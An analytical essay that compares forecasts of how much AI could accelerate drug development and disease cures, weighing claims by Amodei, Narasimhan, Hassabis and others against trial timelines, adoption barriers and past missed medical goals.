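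Recursive self-improvement plays only a small part in Amodei's forecast. He writes in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the results. On this view, an intelligence explosion would affect when his decade begins more than how much medicine achieves during it.

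His prediction for cancer shows how ambitious the forecast is, because he thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year and says that most cancer is therefore on course to disappear this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. Some of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which better biology can't repeat.

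### What Amodei told investors

Amodei made a bolder claim in the video with which Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public on 10 November 2026. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes two differences from the essay. The essay's decade began only once powerful AI existed, and its goals varied by disease. Amodei expected some rare and difficult cancers to remain. He predicted that Alzheimer's would be preventable but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He expected treatment to improve for heart disease, among other illnesses, and thought that most mental illness could probably be cured, though conditions rooted in brain structure might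 be harder.

The letter to investors from Anthropic's seven founders is also more careful than the video. According to Constantin, they wrote that AI will greatly accelerate medicine, "potentially curing" diseases including cancer and Alzheimer's. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei returned to the forecast of a century's progress in a decade and added that "all we have are early results". He said that experiments and clinical trials would still take time, although AI could speed them up substantially.

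Anthropic's own research institute had already described the difficulty in *When AI builds itself*. The paper says that recursive self-improvement could bring many of the benefits in Amodei's essay, quickly in some fields, and that more intelligence might help people run more productive clinical trials. But it says Anthropic can't predict what fully automated AI development would mean for most people's daily lives. *When AI builds itself* argues that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use, and that bottlenecks will still decide how fast most people feel the change, however fast laboratories move. This is consistent with a laboratory making a century's worth of discoveries in ten years. It is harder to reconcile with four of the most common kinds of illness becoming things of the past, because patients would have to feel that change within the decade.

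Alzheimer's is probably the hardest of the four to fit into the schedule. The disease develops over many years, so a prevention trial has to follow healthy people for a long time. The A4 study began enrolling older people without symptoms in 2014 and treated each for about four and a half years. In 2023, nine years after enrollment began, it reported that the drug had not slowed their decline. A much stronger drug or a good early marker would shorten the next trial, but doctors would then have to give the drug to millions of people before the disease became rare.

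Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timetable impossible. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus objected that cancer is many diseases and that curing mental illness so soon is "absolute fantasy" (Marcus 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*). Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, said that Vertex had assessed about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own (Ramesh 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). This is a good reason to distrust companies' claims about their present tools, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will do by 2036. Producing a drug without human help is also a stricter test than helping people make drugs faster.

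### A third less time: the Novartis forecast

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, gives the clearest low forecast. In November 2026 he told the Financial Times that he disagreed with predictions of curing cancer in 5 to 10 years. He expects AI to cut average drug development time from 12 years to 8 within the next decade, according to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He also hopes the success rate of drugs entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

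Narasimhan's main reason is that people understand little of what happens inside the body, only about 5% by Novartis's estimate. He thinks AI does better at programming and language because people understand those far more fully. The 5% can't be a measurement, since nobody knows how much there is to understand. But the comparison with programming is sound, because AI has plenty of data there and can check its answers quickly.

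At an Anthropic event earlier in 2026, Narasimhan divided the 12 years into waiting for information, waiting for operations and waiting for biology, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. Waiting for biology covers cell tests, animal tests and human trials, and he doesn't expect it to shrink much. The other two make up about 40% of the total, or 4.8 years. Removing them completely would leave 7.2 years, so a fall to 8 years would mean removing about five-sixths of the non-biological delay. Narasimhan is therefore quite optimistic about what AI can do with paperwork, planning and data.

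Novartis has found that AI saves the most time before the first human trial. That stage takes four years on average, and AI can shorten it by up to two. The other two years in his forecast must come from later stages, where recruitment and contracts cause much of the delay.

"Within the next decade" is a faster timeline than it sounds, because drugs approved in late 2036 will have taken eight years only if companies begin work on them by late 2028. That gives the industry two years to change how it works. Even if AI cut development time to eight years tomorrow, the first drugs developed entirely in the new way would not arrive until late 2034.

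Cutting development time from 12 years to 8 makes each drug arrive 1.5 times as fast, and raising the success rate from 8% to 12% yields 1.5 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. If companies start the same number of projects as before, shorter development brings approvals forward and causes a temporary surge, but only the higher success rate raises the yearly number of approvals in the long run. Multiplying the two gains would therefore overstate that number.

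### Hassabis on months instead of years

At the other extreme, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs said in 2025 that AI might conquer all disease within about ten years, according to 赵. Ramesh reports that Hassabis has also suggested AI could cut drug development from about ten years to months or even weeks, although he acknowledged that researchers must still find out whether a compound works and has harmful side effects.

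If the forecast of months or weeks includes trials, it can't be right for most diseases, because patients often have to take a drug for longer than that before anyone can tell whether it helps. It is much more reasonable if it refers to designing the drug. By Novartis's figures, cutting the four years before human trials to a few weeks would reduce the total from 12 years to about 8. Narasimhan reaches the same total by other means, so the two forecasts can imply the same wait for patients even though one is given in weeks and the other in years.

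### Slow adoption

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades. They expect the change to be slow because somebody has to turn each new AI method into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from replacing steam engines with electric motors, because their owners first had to rearrange the whole building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, but they give no figure for drug development.

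Amodei anticipates part of this objection. He writes that medicine has an unusually good record of using its inventions, and that although drugs are slow to develop, doctors generally prescribe them once they exist. This is a fair answer for approved drugs but less convincing for the research itself. Hospitals, ethics committees and regulators would have to adopt new ways of working before trials could speed up, and Amodei himself complains of their bureaucracy.

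Evidence from AI laboratories partly supports each side. The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in just over a year, far faster than factories adopted electricity. But Anthropic's engineers, unlike hospitals running trials, build the tool they use, can undo most mistakes in minutes and don't need a regulator's permission.

### Could robots multiply the laboratories?

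In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought dispute the assumption that physical work will stay slow. In their scenario, AI would first direct human workers and get far more out of existing factories. Robots would then take over the manual work and build more robots and factories, so that the stock of both could double about once a year. They think very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

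Doubling once a year would give 32 times as many robots after five years and about 1,000 times as many after ten. If even a small part of this growth went to science, it would remove many of the constraints on laboratories, including the cost of equipment and the lack of people to run it. It would also weaken the limits Benjamin Jones describes, which depend on how much research spending goes to tasks that don't improve.

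The argument is strongest for output per year, since extra laboratories would not make cells grow faster. Trials in people are also limited by the number of patients. Insilico expects to spend 26 months finding 320 people with one lung disease. Better-staffed hospitals would help, but 32 times as many trials for the same disease would compete for the same patients. The growth could also start only after AI had taken over most of the thinking and robots could do general manual work, so it would come late in any forecast for just the next ten years.

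### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What speeds up | By how much | By when | What happens to the slow steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Progress in biology and medicine | About 10 times | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | A drug takes about a year, with many in parallel and a few tries each |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The end of four kinds of illness | No multiple | Before late 2036 | AI speeds up trials, but they still take time |
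| Hassabis, 2025 | The end of all disease | No multiple | About 2035 | Drugs still need testing for benefit and harm |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Physical production | Doubles about once a year with robots | After AI automates most thinking | Robots build more equipment |
| Narasimhan, November 2026 | Time per drug and success rate | 12 years to 8, and 8% to 12% | Within a decade | Animal tests and human trials remain |
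| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI's effects on the economy and society | No multiple | Over decades | Organisations and safety needs slow adoption |

Two of these forecasts imply very different numbers of drug approvals. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. At a success rate of 8%, that takes about 625 drugs entering human trials each year. If the success rate rose to Narasimhan's 12%, the same 625 drugs would produce 75 approvals. If Amodei's tenfold rate applied to approvals, there would be 500 a year.

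Reaching 500 new drugs a year is possible on paper. If AI raised the success rate to 40%, companies would need to start trials of 1,250 drugs a year, twice as many as now. But even if every drug in Phase 3 succeeded, 500 would have to enter that phase each year, compared with about 100 at today's pass rates. Hospitals could manage that only if trials became much smaller or many more places and patients took part. Amodei also asks what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would achieve, rather than measuring progress by the number of drugs. One cure for a common cancer would matter more than dozens of slightly better blood-pressure pills.

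Most of these forecasters have a financial interest in what people believe. Amodei made his November forecast in a video meant to sell shares, and Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The company now runs its own drug programmes, most of which haven't reached human trials. It bought the drug-discovery company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million (Business Chief, *Why Anthropic has appointed Novartis's CEO to its Board*). Hassabis's Isomorphic Labs announced in November that it had raised another $5 billion.

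Narasimhan has interests on both sides. He runs Novartis, a drug company that might benefit if investors think AI firms can't replace it, but Novartis also works with Isomorphic, and he sits on Anthropic's board, as pharmaphorum's *Novartis CEO joins board of "responsible" AI firm Anthropic* reports. His willingness to contradict Anthropic's chief executive in public makes his forecast more credible. His figures have changed, though. At the Anthropic event he saw room to double the success rate from 8% to 16%, whereas in November he hoped for 12% within a decade.

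### When does the decade start?

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, so his forecast depends as much on that date as on his assumptions about trials. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. If it arrived in 2027 or 2028, his original forecast would come true between 2032 and 2038. His November statement sets a deadline of late 2036 regardless of when powerful AI arrives. Meeting that deadline would require powerful AI by about 2031 if medicine then needed five years, and would require it to exist already if medicine needed ten.

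AI companies may also choose to go more slowly than they could. In an interview on the day of the listing, Amodei compared the pace of AI to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now do 200. Huamani reports him saying that Anthropic drives at perhaps 90 and uses the surplus to build the model properly. That approach may well be wise, but it would delay the cures.

In August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff and the American public. *The AI expectations gap*, published that October, reports that 91% of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differ mainly over how AI will progress. Anthropic's staff have better information because they see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of very capable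 AI, and many presumably own shares in it.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict events. In spring 2026 it asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If Amodei's decade started then, the century's worth of medical progress would be complete between 2052 and 2060. Powerful AI could come sooner, since Amodei's definition requires it to excel only in most relevant fields, not in every occupation. Even so, two people who agree with him about biology could differ by twenty years on when cancer will be rare, because they expect powerful AI at different times.

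AI doesn't improve at everything at once, either, so there may be no clear starting date. It already does mathematics that a Nobel Prize winner would envy, but in biology the evidence is still preliminary. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported in September that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. If so, it is the kind of enabling discovery that Amodei's argument depends on. Researchers still have to find out how well it works in human cells and whether it is safe in patients, which took 11 years for CRISPR.

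### How earlier forecasts have fared

Amodei has a reasonable record on AI itself. He told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he hadn't foreseen how far AI's programming would get ahead of its other skills. His predictions with specific dates have tended to be too early. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, it was writing just over 80% of the code in Anthropic's shared codebase. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, a figure that Anthropic says includes scripts and experimental code. Even if the prediction came true at Anthropic by that measure, Anthropic makes the tool, and most other companies were further behind.

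Medical forecasts have missed by much more. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He had reason for optimism because scientists had just finished sequencing the human genome and the first drugs aimed at specific cancer mutations were working well. But nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, and the death rate had fallen by only about a sixth since 2003. The missed goal shows that an expert who understood cancer, and whose institute paid for much of the research, could mistake faster discovery for a coming end to the disease. It doesn't prove that Amodei is wrong, since researchers then didn't have powerful AI.

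The AI companies' own medical deadlines have also started to slip. Isomorphic's first human trial is now due a year later than Hassabis expected. In August 2026, Amodei said that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).
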